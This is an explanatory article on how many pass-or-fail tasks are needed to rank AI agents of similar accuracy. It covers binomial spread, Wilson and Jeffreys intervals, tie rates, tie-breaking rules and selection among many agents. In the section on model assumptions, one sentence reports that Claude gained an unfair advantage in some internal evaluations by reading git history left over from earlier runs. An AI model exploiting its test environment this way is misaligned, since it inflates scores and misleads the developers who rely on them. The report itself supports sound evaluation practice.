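# How many evaluation tasks are needed to rank AI agents of similar accuracy

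## What does a score on 20 pass-or-fail tasks say about an agent?

An AI agent is a language model together with the prompts, tools and code through which it acts, for example to fix a bug or rebook a flight. Developers often swap in a newer model, rewrite a prompt or add a tool, and then have to decide which version to keep. Usually they run every version on the same collection of tasks, called the evaluation set, and keep the one that passes the most. These sets are often small because every task needs a working environment and a reliable way to check the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. It argues that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small sample is enough to reveal. It adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder sets. Ranking becomes difficult at that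 stage, when the candidates are only a few percentage points apart.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. A grader, often an ordinary program, marks each run 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The agent's score is the number or share of tasks it passes. Its true accuracy, which nobody can observe, is the share it would pass over unlimited tasks and runs of the same kind. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* between benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a set) and generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). True accuracy here means generalized accuracy. Developers care about how an agent will handle future requests, so the 20 tasks matter only as a sample of those requests.

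Suppose agent A has a true accuracy of 50% and agent B has 55%. A developer who knows neither figure runs each agent once on 20 tasks.

### How far a score strays from the true accuracy

Write p for an agent's true accuracy and n for the number of tasks. If the runs are independent, their probabilities multiply, so any particular sequence of k passes and n − k failures has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Many sequences give the same score. The number of ways to place k passes among n tasks is n! / (k! (n − k)!), written C(n, k), and therefore

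P(score = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

The number of tasks an agent passes follows a binomial distribution. Agent A has 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of passes and failures, and 184,756 of them contain exactly 10 passes, so its score matches its true accuracy of 50% only 17.6% of the time. A passes between 8 and 12 tasks 74% of the time. In the other 26%, it scores 35% or lower, or 65% or higher. Agent B is most likely to pass 11 tasks, but it passes 10 or fewer about 41% of the time.

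The mean and the spread follow from a single run. A run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. It lies 1 − p above the mean with probability p, and p below the mean with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, or variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Means add up over runs, and so do variances when the runs are independent. The number of passes therefore has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the score as a share:

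√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard deviation of the score is 2.24 tasks, or 11.2 points, for agent A and 11.1 points for agent B. Each of the 20 tasks is worth 5 points, so a score of 52% or 53% is impossible. The difference in quality between A and B is also 5 points, or one task, while chance typically moves each agent's score by more than two tasks.

The standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. It falls to 5.6 points with 80 tasks and to 5 points, equal to the gap, with 100. It also depends on the agent's true accuracy, p, and is largest when p is 50%. When p is 90%, it is 6.7 points on 20 tasks.

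### Accuracy, choice and significance

Suppose the developer sees 11 passes for B and 10 for A. The developer might ask how accurate B is, which agent to keep, or whether the difference is statistically significant. The first question calls for a range of plausible values. The difference is significant, by convention, if two equally accurate agents would produce one at least this large less than 5% of the time. People often treat the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another, and in particular they read "not significant" as "equally good".

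In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) call a pair of agents "unresolved" when a test cannot separate them. They state that this shows insufficient evidence and does not prove equal performance. Small sets leave most close pairs unresolved. By their formula, an exact test on shared tasks needs a lead of at least six tasks even in the best case, which is 30 percentage points on a set of 20. A developer who waited for a significant result before preferring B to A would rarely get one.

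The developer still has to choose an agent to ship. If A and B cost the same and neither is already in use, choosing the wrong one loses 5 points of accuracy, and there is no reason to require stronger evidence for one than for the other. The evaluation should therefore be judged first by its probability of correct selection, which is the chance that it picks the agent with the highest true accuracy. The term comes from ranking and selection, the branch of statistics concerned with finding the best of several options from noisy samples. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) explains that no fixed amount of data can guarantee a correct choice when the options are close enough together. In 1954, Robert Bechhofer addressed this problem with an indifference zone, a range of differences too small to matter to the person choosing.

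*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* used data from a completed trial to examine what would have happened with fewer patients. As the number of patients fell, the significance test failed to find a difference more and more often, but the decision to adopt the treatment hardly changed. This was a favourable case because the treatment both saved money and improved health. Two agents 5 points apart leave much less room for error, so a small sample may not work as well for choosing between them, though it still makes sense to focus on the decision rather than on statistical significance.

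### Putting a range around one score

Estimation still matters, because the better of two agents may not be good enough to release. The standard tool is a confidence interval, a rule that turns a score into a range. A 95% rule should produce ranges that contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated evaluations, and the share it actually achieves is its coverage. The textbook rule relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows roughly a normal, bell-shaped curve. With p̂ for the observed score as a share, the interval is

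p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

The normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 33.2% to 76.8% for 11 passes out of 20, which looks reasonable. However, it works badly near 0% and 100% because it calculates the spread from the observed score as if that were the true accuracy. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, the interval has zero width at 100%, as if 20 runs could establish its accuracy with certainty. At 17, 18 or 19 passes, the interval extends above 100%.

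The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids the substitution. It keeps every value of p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of that value's own standard deviations. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with k passes and z = 1.96, gives

(k + z²/2 ± z × √(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

For 11 passes out of 20, the numerator is 12.92 ± 4.76 and the denominator is 23.84, so the interval runs from 34.2% to 74.2%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the agent's accuracy before any run, and updates it with the results. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) tabulates intervals for one standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, and gives a range of 33.8% to 74.9%. By either method, 11 passes are compatible with an agent that fails almost two tasks in three and with one that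 passes almost three in four.

The methods agree in the middle of the scale and part company towards the top. Since the binomial formula gives the probability of every score, it also gives the exact coverage of each rule on 20 tasks:

| True accuracy | Coverage of the normal-approximation interval | Coverage of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 55% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
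| 95% | 63.9% | 92.5% |

An agent with a true accuracy of 95% passes all 20 tasks 36% of the time, and each time the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width. Its good coverage at a true accuracy of 50% is partly luck. Brown and colleagues calculated that coverage there is 95.9% with 20 observations, but 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. Coverage varies like this because only a limited number of scores are possible, so a tiny change in the number of tasks or the true accuracy can make the interval for one of those scores miss the true value. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

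Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of confidence interval on simulated AI evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then computed each kind of interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often it contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal-approximation interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval, which estimates spread by resampling the observed results, also contained it too rarely on small datasets. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated confidence levels at every size.

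The simulation favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumed as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing accuracies from other distributions. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide on small sets, which is a cautious error, and the effect faded as the amount of data grew. They also applied the methods to a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, in which agents typed strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. On this benchmark, the normal approximation produced some intervals of zero width and others that extended outside the range from 0 to 100%.

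Later comparisons agree that the normal approximation should be replaced but differ over what should replace it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals gave the best balance of coverage and width on simulated pass-or-fail data, and made Wilson the default in its software. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wilson coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the nominal 95%, with a low of 89% for 11 observations and a true value of 95%. It recommends the slightly wider Agresti–Coull interval. For a score of 11 out of 20, the choice among these intervals hardly matters. A better formula makes the error bar more accurate, but it doesn't add information to a 20-task result.

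### What the simple model takes for granted

The binomial model treats the 20 tasks as independent draws from the kind of work the agent will do, but they need not be equally hard. If the developer draws them at random from a large pool, each run passes with a probability equal to the pool's average pass rate, and the formula holds exactly. Tasks collected from past failures over-represent whatever the current version gets wrong, so its score will probably understate its accuracy on everyday requests, and the comparison may unfairly favor a competing agent.

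Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. In an extreme case, an agent would pass or fail all the tasks in a group together. If the 20 tasks formed four such groups of five, they would provide only as much information as four independent tasks, and the standard deviation of agent A's score would be 25 points instead of 11. Bowyer and colleagues simulated milder grouping and found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups kept the right coverage at all sizes. The testing environment can also link tasks. Anthropic reports that in some internal evaluations Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, the record of code changes, left over from earlier runs.

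The model also assumes one run per task, so five tasks run four times each don't count as 20 tasks. A score can also be stable without being accurate. An agent that always solves half of the pool's tasks and never solves the rest would get the same score every time on a fixed set, but its score would still vary by 11 points from one random set of 20 to the next. Real agents' scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that, in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the same agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The calculation for comparing two agents changes when tasks are run more than once or when both agents are tested on the same tasks.

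The score also depends on how accurate the grader is. Suppose it accepts 90% of successful runs and rejects 90% of failed ones. Agent A's expected score stays at 50%, but agent B's drops from 55% to 54%, because the errors shrink every gap by a factor of 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for developers who know both rates. They add the rejection rate to the measured pass rate, subtract 1, and divide by the same factor: (0.54 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.55. In practice, developers have to estimate the two rates from runs with known outcomes, which adds uncertainty. Faulty grading can also distort a score far more than sampling error does. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95%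 after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave it a less restrictive set of surrounding tools.

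## How often does the better of two agents win on 20 tasks, and how often do they tie?

If a developer runs agent A (true accuracy 50%) and agent B (55%) on 20 tasks each, the binomial formula gives the exact probability that B scores higher, ties or scores lower. This assumes the two scores are independent, as they would be if each agent had its own random sample of 20 tasks.

### Adding up every pair of scores

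Each agent can score anything from 0 to 20, which makes 21 × 21 = 441 possible pairs of scores. The scores are equal in 21 of these pairs, B leads in 210 and A leads in 210. Because the scores are independent, the probability of a pair is the product of two binomial probabilities. The most likely pair is 10 passes for A and 11 for B, with a probability of 0.176 × 0.177, or 3.1%. With X for A's score and Y for B's, the three totals are

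P(B ahead) = Σ P(Y = y) × P(X < y)

P(tie) = Σ P(X = k) × P(Y = k)

P(A ahead) = Σ P(X = x) × P(Y < x),

where each sum runs from 0 to 20. Agent B finishes ahead 56.4% of the time, the agents tie 11.9% of the time, and the worse agent, A, finishes ahead 31.7% of the time. If the developer settles ties by flipping a coin, half of them go to B, and the probability of correct selection is 56.4% + 6.0%, or 62.4%. Choosing without running anything would be right 50% of the time. The 40 runs therefore add about 12 points.

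A normal approximation gives almost the same answer and makes the reason easier to see. B's lead averages one task. The variances of the two scores add up to 20 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.2475 = 9.95, so the lead has a standard deviation of 3.15 tasks. Its average is therefore only 0.32 standard deviations above zero, and a normal distribution with that average is positive 62.4% of the time. For true accuracies p and q, with q the higher, the general formula is

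P(correct) ≈ Φ(√n × (q − p) / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The normal curve is continuous and has no ties. Cutting it at zero has roughly the same effect as giving half of the ties to each agent.

### How much a lead is worth

In practice the developer sees one pair of scores. Suppose the developer knows that one agent has a true accuracy of 50% and the other 55%, has no idea which is which, and sees scores of 10 and 11. Either the better agent scored 11 and the worse one 10, or the reverse. Both explanations contain the same binomial coefficients, C(20, 10) and C(20, 11), which cancel when one probability is divided by the other. What remains depends only on the lead, d tasks:

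[(q / (1 − q)) / (p / (1 − p))]^d.

The expression in square brackets is the odds ratio, which here is (0.55/0.45) / (0.5/0.5) = 1.22. An agent that leads by one task is therefore 1.22 times as likely to be the better agent as the worse one, which is a probability of 55%. The probability is 65% for a lead of three tasks and 77% for a lead of six. When the scores are tied, d is zero and the odds are even, so a tie gives no information about which agent is better.

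These figures assume the gap is known to be 5 points. If a developer doesn't know the gap, a large lead is also evidence that the gap is larger, which makes the leader a safer choice than the figures suggest. A one-task lead is still weak evidence unless the agents' accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

### Larger gaps and higher accuracies

The same sums give the following results for other pairs of agents on 20 tasks:

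| True accuracies | Better agent ahead | Tie | Worse agent ahead | Correct selection, with a coin flip for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 48.8% | 12.4% | 38.8% | 55.0% |
| 50% and 55% | 56.4% | 11.9% | 31.7% | 62.4% |
| 50% and 60% | 68.5% | 10.3% | 21.2% | 73.7% |
| 50% and 70% | 87.5% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 90.3% |
| 90% and 95% | 61.4% | 21.2% | 17.4% | 72.0% |

Twenty tasks are reasonably good for detecting a 20-point improvement but almost useless for detecting a 2-point one. Choosing the worse agent also sacrifices less accuracy when the two are close. The expected loss, meaning the average true accuracy given up by sometimes choosing the worse agent, is the chance of a wrong choice times the gap. It is 0.9 points for the 2-point gap, 1.9 for the 5-point gap, 2.6 for the 10-point gap and 1.9 for the 20-point gap. Of these four cases, the 10-point gap has the largest expected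 loss because a wrong choice gives up a substantial amount of accuracy and still happens a quarter of the time.

The last row has the same 5-point gap as the second, but the probability of correct selection is almost 10 points higher because scores vary less near 100%. (The normal approximation gives 73%, which is slightly too high because it is less accurate near the ends of the scale.) The agent at 90% fails two tasks on average and the agent at 95% fails one, so the expected lead is still one task, but the standard deviation of the lead falls from 3.15 tasks to 1.66. The agents' odds ratio is 2.11, so an agent with a one-task lead is the better one with a probability of 68%, compared with 55% in the middle of the scale.

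Wu and Chen (2026), in *Least-Favorable Location for Binomial Top-t Selection*, work out exactly where a given gap is hardest to see. For a gap δ and a lower accuracy p, they write the variance of the difference between two runs as

(1 − δ²) / 2 − 2(p − (1 − δ) / 2)².

The squared term is zero when p is (1 − δ)/2, which puts the two agents at equal distances on either side of 50%. For a 5-point gap, the hardest pair is 47.5% and 52.5%, a negligible change from 50% and 55%. The variance formula only supports the approximation, but Wu and Chen prove that the same pair is hardest for the exact probability, with ties broken by a coin flip and any set of two or more tasks. They credit an earlier proof by Eaton and Gleser, which required at least four tasks and at least 1/δ tasks, or 20 for a 5-point gap. With a single task and the same gap, the chance of choosing correctly is 52.5% at any level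 of accuracy.

A 5-point gap is as easy to detect between agents at 5% and 10% as between agents at 90% and 95%, because swapping passes and failures turns one case into the other. But the gap usually changes with task difficulty, so picking very easy or very hard tasks won't necessarily help developers rank agents. Suppose easier tasks multiplied both agents' odds of passing by nine. Agent A would rise from 50% to 90%, but agent B would rise only from 55% to 91.7%. The gap would shrink to 1.7 points, and the normal approximation puts the probability of correct selection at about 57%, lower than on the original tasks.

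### How often two agents tie

The tie rate is easiest to calculate when the two agents are equally good. The probability that both score k out of n tasks is the square of the binomial probability of k, so the tie rate is the sum of these squares for k from 0 to n. This is the two-agent case of a general formula that *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives for any number of equally good options.

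At a true accuracy of 50% there is a shortcut. The agents tie exactly when one agent's passes and the other agent's failures add up to 20. Every pass and every failure has a probability of one half, so this is the chance that 40 fair coins show exactly 20 heads:

C(40, 20) / 2^40 = 12.5%.

Two agents that each pass 90% of tasks tie 21.4% of the time on a set of 20, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible score. Most of their scores fall on the few values near 20, so they tie more often than at accuracies closer to 50%. Two agents that each pass 99% of tasks tie 70% of the time, usually because both pass every task, and two agents that each pass 1% tie just as often.

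The tie rate falls slowly as the number of tasks grows. The difference between two equal agents' scores has a standard deviation of √(2np(1 − p)). A normal curve centred on zero with this standard deviation has a height of 1 / (2√(πnp(1 − p))) at zero. Because scores are one task apart, this height approximates the probability of a tie. At 50% accuracy, the formula simplifies to 1/√(πn), so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the tie rate, from 24.6% on 5 tasks to 12.5% on 20 and 6.3% on 80.

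A tie on 20 tasks is very weak evidence that two agents are equally good. Two agents with 50% success rates tie 12.5% of the time, and agents with success rates of 50% and 60% tie 10.3% of the time, so a tie is only 1.2 times as likely with no gap as with a 10-point gap. More tasks would give a more precise estimate of the gap but could never prove that it is zero because, as Xu and colleagues show, an arbitrarily small change in the true success rates would make equal agents unequal. If a procedure wrongly declares unequal agents equal at most, say, 5% of the time, it can therefore declare truly equal agents equal at most 5% of the time after any finite number of tasks.

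### Tie-breaking rules

Ranking and selection traditionally breaks ties with a coin flip. Sobel and Huyett's *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957), the standard early work on choosing among pass-or-fail options, tabulates sample sizes for gaps of 5 to 50 points. Their procedure, summarized in Georgia Tech's course notes *Comparing Systems*, gives every option the same number of trials and selects the one with the most successes, choosing at random if there is a tie. A coin flip treats the agents symmetrically and is easy to analyse, but developers often have a version already in use and prefer a rule that takes this into account.

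Some automated systems that improve agents keep the incumbent unless a new candidate beats it. *VideoEvolve* (2026) repeatedly rewrites the harness (the instructions and code around a fixed model) of an agent that locates moments in videos. It runs each candidate and the incumbent on the same batch of examples, and the candidate goes on to a further validation test only if it scores strictly higher. *KPHarness* (2026) applies a similar process to agents that play games, but it deducts a margin from the candidate's advantage and then resolves ties in the candidate's favour.

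On pass-or-fail tasks, these two rules are equivalent if the margin is above zero and at most one task out of 20, and they differ otherwise. Scores can only differ by whole tasks, so with a margin in that range, a candidate that wins ties after the deduction still needs a lead of at least one task, which is also what "strictly higher" requires.

The tie-breaking rule affects which mistakes a developer makes. If the candidate is 5 points better than the incumbent, the developer adopts it 56.4% of the time when ties go to the incumbent and 68.3% of the time when ties go to the candidate. If the candidate is 5 points worse, the developer wrongly adopts it 31.7% of the time under the first rule and 43.6% under the second. When candidates are as likely to be 5 points better as 5 points worse, both rules lead to the correct choice 62.4% of the time, the same as breaking ties with a coin flip, because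 a tie gives no information about which agent is better.

A tie rule can therefore improve the choice only by using something other than the tied scores. A developer could use the record of earlier changes. If 70% of new candidates are 5 points better than the incumbent and 30% are 5 points worse, choosing the candidate is right in 70% of ties, and raises the overall probability of correct selection from 60.0% under the cautious rule to 64.7%. If most changes do harm, keeping the incumbent is better. A developer could also use cost. *Validation-Frontier Representation Selection under Constrained Observation* (2026), which is about choosing the data a classifier should observe, settles ties in favour of the option whose data cost less. The equivalent for two tied agents would be to keep the cheaper or faster one. This seems the most sensible rule when the costs differ noticeably, because the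 saving is certain and the difference in accuracy is unknown.

The developer can also report no winner when the agents tie. This avoids the 6.0% of cases in which a coin flip would have chosen A, but not the 31.7% in which A finishes ahead, so it is a weak safeguard. A tie is still a natural time to run more tasks if the developer has the budget.

### The earliest or the latest candidate

When a search produces a long series of candidates, several may share the top score, and the search must return one of them, usually the earliest or the latest. One argument for the latest is that the search had more feedback by then. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) tested whether this choice matters. An AI model wrote 60 candidate harnesses per search for the same language model, which had to classify legal cases, symptoms and chemical reactions. They then measured the selected candidate's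 accuracy on separate test examples.

The simplest version of the search used one fixed subset of the validation examples throughout. With 7% of the examples, which is only eight, between 13 and 16 of the 60 candidates shared the top score. With 20%, or 26 examples, between 4 and 12 did. (Ties for first place become a larger problem as more candidates compete.) A variant drew a new random subset for each round of candidates and had fewer ties. The average test accuracies over three searches were as follows:

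| Search method | Share of examples used | Candidates sharing the top score | Test accuracy, earliest | Test accuracy, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subset | 7% | 13–16 | 45.2% | 41.8% |
| New random subsets | 7% | 2–5 | 47.0% | 45.6% |
| Fixed subset | 20% | 4–12 | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| New random subsets | 20% | 1–2 | 48.2% | 47.9% |

Choosing the earliest candidate did slightly better in every row, and by 3.4 points in the row with the most ties. One plausible explanation is that later candidates had adapted to the few examples used for scoring. The evidence is weak because each average comes from three searches, and in the row with the largest difference the standard deviation between searches was 3.2 points for the earliest candidate and 1.0 for the latest. Still, the experiment shows that the tie rule can matter a good deal when a quarter of the candidates are tied. Miyai and colleagues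 chose the earliest for their main results, partly because it favoured the simpler methods they were comparing with their own. Meta-Harness, the search system they built on, also returns the first candidate that reaches the best score.

Their own method had no ties at the top. It tests candidates on different subsets and weights each result by how likely the method was to pick that example, so its estimated scores can take many more values than a simple count of passes. This removes the need for a tie rule, but a developer who uses finer scores to break ties may still be choosing at random. When the researchers tested all 60 candidates from one search on the full validation set, the rank correlation between estimated and full scores was only 0.13 at the 7% budget.

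### How ties change a reported ranking accuracy

Researchers who study small evaluations often report how often they rank two agents correctly. That figure depends on how they count ties. For two pairs of agents with a 5-point gap, the same 20-task evaluation gives these results:

| Treatment of ties | 50% and 55% | 90% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 68.3% | 82.6% |
| Leave out | 64.0% | 77.9% |
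| Count as half correct | 62.4% | 72.0% |
| Count as failures | 56.4% | 61.4% |

The choice of convention for counting ties changes the reported ranking accuracy by 12 points for the agents near 50%, about as much as doubling the gap from 5 to 10 points would. For the agents near the top of the scale, it changes the accuracy by 21 points. Counting ties as failures also makes the comparison with chance misleading. Under that convention, a 20-task evaluation ranks agents at 50% and 52% correctly only 48.8% of the time, which looks worse than guessing. But guessing always picks a winner, so it never loses credit for ties. Counting ties as half correct makes the comparison fair.

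All of these conventions are in use, although authors often apply them to individual comparisons rather than to whole evaluations. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) counts a tie as one half in the probability that one method improves on another, and as 1 in the probability that it matches or exceeds the other. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) counts a tie as a win for neither research agent. Its scores have three decimal places, and only 4 of 168 pairs tied on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other, so the convention makes little difference there. The table behind these counts omits a row in which five entries had perfect scores, which alone would have added 10 tied pairs.

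Leaving ties out measures only how often the better agent wins when the two scores differ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties when comparing models by human preference and describes this as a best-case analysis. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real scientific requests to agents, also excludes ties from its win rates, but gives the number of decisive pairs where it matters. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) reports, as diagnostics, the tie rate, the raw win rate and a win rate that counts each tie as half a win. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties is the simplest solution, because readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

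Excluding ties also makes an evaluation look more accurate when it leaves close comparisons undecided. Suppose an evaluator counts any lead of three tasks or fewer as a tie. For agents at 50% and 55%, the evaluation would then pick the better agent in about 74% of the comparisons it decided, compared with 64% when only equal scores count as ties, but it would leave about 71% of comparisons undecided.

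Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found this problem in machine translation research, where automatic metrics are meant to rank translations as human experts do. They grouped one leading metric's scores into a few wide bands, which created more ties. When all the translations of a sentence tied, the usual correlation formula was undefined, so that sentence was left out of the average. The metric's reported correlation with human judgments rose by a large margin, even though its scores now distinguished between fewer translations.

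Deutsch and colleagues also give a small example in which the treatment of ties reverses the ranking of two metrics. Human experts score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The first metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. The second scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets six pairs wrong because it gives different scores to the four translations that the experts scored equally. Three correlation formulas that the field had used gave the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78. They proposed counting a tie as correct when the human scores also tie, which gives the second metric 60% and the first 93%.

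Their solution only partly applies to agents. Two translations can both be free of errors, but two different agents rarely have exactly the same true accuracy, so a tie between agents is usually a failure to find a real difference. However, if the gap is inside the evaluator's indifference zone, where either agent is an acceptable choice, a tie should not count as a mistake.

### Why repeated evaluations can agree without being informative

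A developer who distrusts one evaluation may repeat it to see whether the result holds. For agents A and B, two independent 20-task evaluations give the same outcome (B ahead, A ahead or a tie) 43% of the time. For two agents that both have 50% accuracy, the figure is 40%. Agreement between two small evaluations is therefore very weak evidence of whether one agent is better, and it can be misleading where ties are common.

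Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with agents that had to recover from failed attempts at computer tasks. They took 12 saved points of failure from the RecoveryBench benchmark and tested three OpenAI models with three ways of recovering: retrying, verifying the work so far, or handing over to a replacement agent. They ran each combination eight times, for 864 attempts in total. They then split the eight runs in half and checked how often both halves had the same best action or the same set of tied actions.

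With one run per action in each half, the two halves agreed 85.4% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the selected actions succeeded in 1.4% of the held-out runs. All of the agreements came from cases where every action had failed in both halves, so the actions tied at zero. The other two models showed the same pattern, with agreement of 77.6% and 73.4% and success rates of 4.5% and 8.3%. Choosing models and actions by agreement led to 1.3% success on held-out runs, compared with 6.5% when choosing by average results. More than half of the 864 attempts failed because the model did not follow the recovery protocol, and these failures still counted towards agreement.

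Shared success can have the same effect. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra had to select the best combination of items under limits on cost and time. With one run per action, the two halves agreed 31.8% of the time, and 31.0 of those percentage points came from matching sets of tied actions. Most of these ties were between actions that had all found the best possible answer. With four runs per action, many ties disappeared and agreement fell to 16.7%, but the success rate of the selected actions rose only from 70% to 71%. Agreement can therefore fall without the choices getting worse.

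Agreement cannot distinguish good agents from bad ones. Xu and colleagues prove that two options with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of wins and ties, over any number of runs, as two options with success rates of 20% and 10%. The second pair is the first with passes and failures swapped, so the gap is the same although the success rates are much lower. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting agreement together with the share of comparisons in which everything failed, the success rate of the selected option on held-out runs, and the overall success rate. The overall success rate is the most useful of these for a developer with two tied agents, because a tie at 0 out of 20 calls for a very different decision from a tie at 20 out of 20.

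## What happens when there are more than two agents?

A developer may need to choose one of three prompts, five models or ten prompt-model combinations. Suppose again that each agent attempts its own random sample of 20 tasks once. The developer keeps the agent with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The probability of correct selection falls quickly as the number of agents increases.

### The chance of picking the best agent

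The simplest case has one better agent and a group of equally good weaker ones. Write m for the number of agents, Y for the better agent's score and X for the score of any one weaker agent. Then

P(correct) = Σ_y P(Y = y) × Σ_i C(m − 1, i) × P(X = y)^i × P(X < y)^(m − 1 − i) / (i + 1),

where y runs from 0 to 20 and i from 0 to m − 1. The first factor is the probability that the better agent passes y tasks. The inner sum covers the cases in which i of the weaker agents also pass y tasks and the rest pass fewer. The better agent then shares first place with i others, and a random choice picks it with probability 1/(i + 1).

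Three agents with true accuracies of 55%, 50% and 50% each attempt 20 tasks, and ties for first place are broken at random. If the better agent passes 13 tasks, each weaker agent passes fewer than 13 with probability 0.868 and exactly 13 with probability 0.074. The better agent then wins outright with probability 0.868², or 0.754. It ties with one rival and beats the other with probability 0.128, and wins half of those ties. It ties with both with probability 0.005, and wins a third of those. Its chance of ranking first with 13 passes is therefore 0.820. It passes exactly 13 tasks 12.2% of the time, so this score adds 10.0 percentage points to its overall chance of ranking first. Adding the contributions of all 21 possible scores gives 46.6%.

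The same sum for other numbers of agents, always with one at 55% and the rest at 50%, gives:

| Number of agents | Best agent chosen | Random choice | Average true accuracy of the chosen agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.4% | 50.0% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 46.6% | 33.3% | 52.3% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 20.0% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 18.5% | 10.0% | 50.9% |

With ten agents, the evaluation identifies the best one nearly twice as often as a random draw would, but it is still wrong more than 80% of the time. After 200 runs, the developer's chosen agent has an average accuracy of 50.9%, compared with 50.5% for an agent chosen at random.

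The best agent still beats any particular rival 62.4% of the time (counting half of the ties), but to finish first it now has to beat all nine. If these nine comparisons were independent, it would win all of them only 1.4% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the best agent has the same score in every comparison, so a lucky score of 14 or 15 beats most of the rivals at once.

Adding candidates can help, since a tenth candidate might be better than the other nine. The table doesn't show this benefit because every extra agent in it is worse than the best one, so adding agents can only make the best one harder to identify. But padding a comparison with minor variations on the same prompt makes it harder to find the best agent, even when the extra runs are free.

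### Estimating the probability by simulation

When every agent has a different true accuracy, the formula gets longer, and a simulation is easier to write. It has four steps:

1. For each agent, draw 20 random numbers between 0 and 1 and count how many fall below its true accuracy. This count is the agent's score.
2. Find the highest score. If several agents share it, pick one of them at random.
3. Record 1 if the chosen agent has the highest true accuracy, and 0 otherwise.
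4. Repeat the first three steps many times and average the records.

The average is an estimate of the probability of correct selection, so it has a sampling error. Each repetition is a pass-or-fail trial, so the formula for the standard deviation of an agent's score applies, with repetitions in place of tasks. The error is at most 1.6 points with 1,000 repetitions and 0.5 points with 10,000. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, recommends reporting this error and found 93 simulation studies in a single volume of one journal that did not mention it. More repetitions make the estimate more precise, but they do not make a 20-task evaluation more reliable.

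The tutorial also advises testing the code on a case with a known answer, because a small mistake can change the results completely. Here, the code should return 62.4% for two agents with accuracies of 50% and 55%.

Now suppose five agents have true accuracies of 50%, 52%, 54%, 56% and 58%. This case is still small enough to calculate without simulation, and the chances of selection are:

| True accuracy | Chance of being chosen |
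|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 52% | 15% |
| 54% | 19% |
| 56% | 24% |
| 58% | 31% |

A simulation with 10,000 repetitions would usually give a result within half a percentage point of the 31%. The developer misses the best agent more than two times in three, but is then more likely to choose a stronger candidate than a weaker one. The chosen agent's accuracy averages 55.0%, compared with 54% for a random choice and 58% for always choosing the best agent.

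### Ties for first place

Ties for first place also become more common. If all the agents are equally good, the probability that one of them wins outright is m × Σ_y P(X = y) × P(X < y)^(m − 1), a formula that also appears in the summary of *Minimizing the probability of a tie for first place*. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of a tie at the top on 20 tasks:

| Number of equal agents | Tie for first, all at 50% | Tie for first, all at 90% |
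|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 31.9% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 43.7% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 59.0% |

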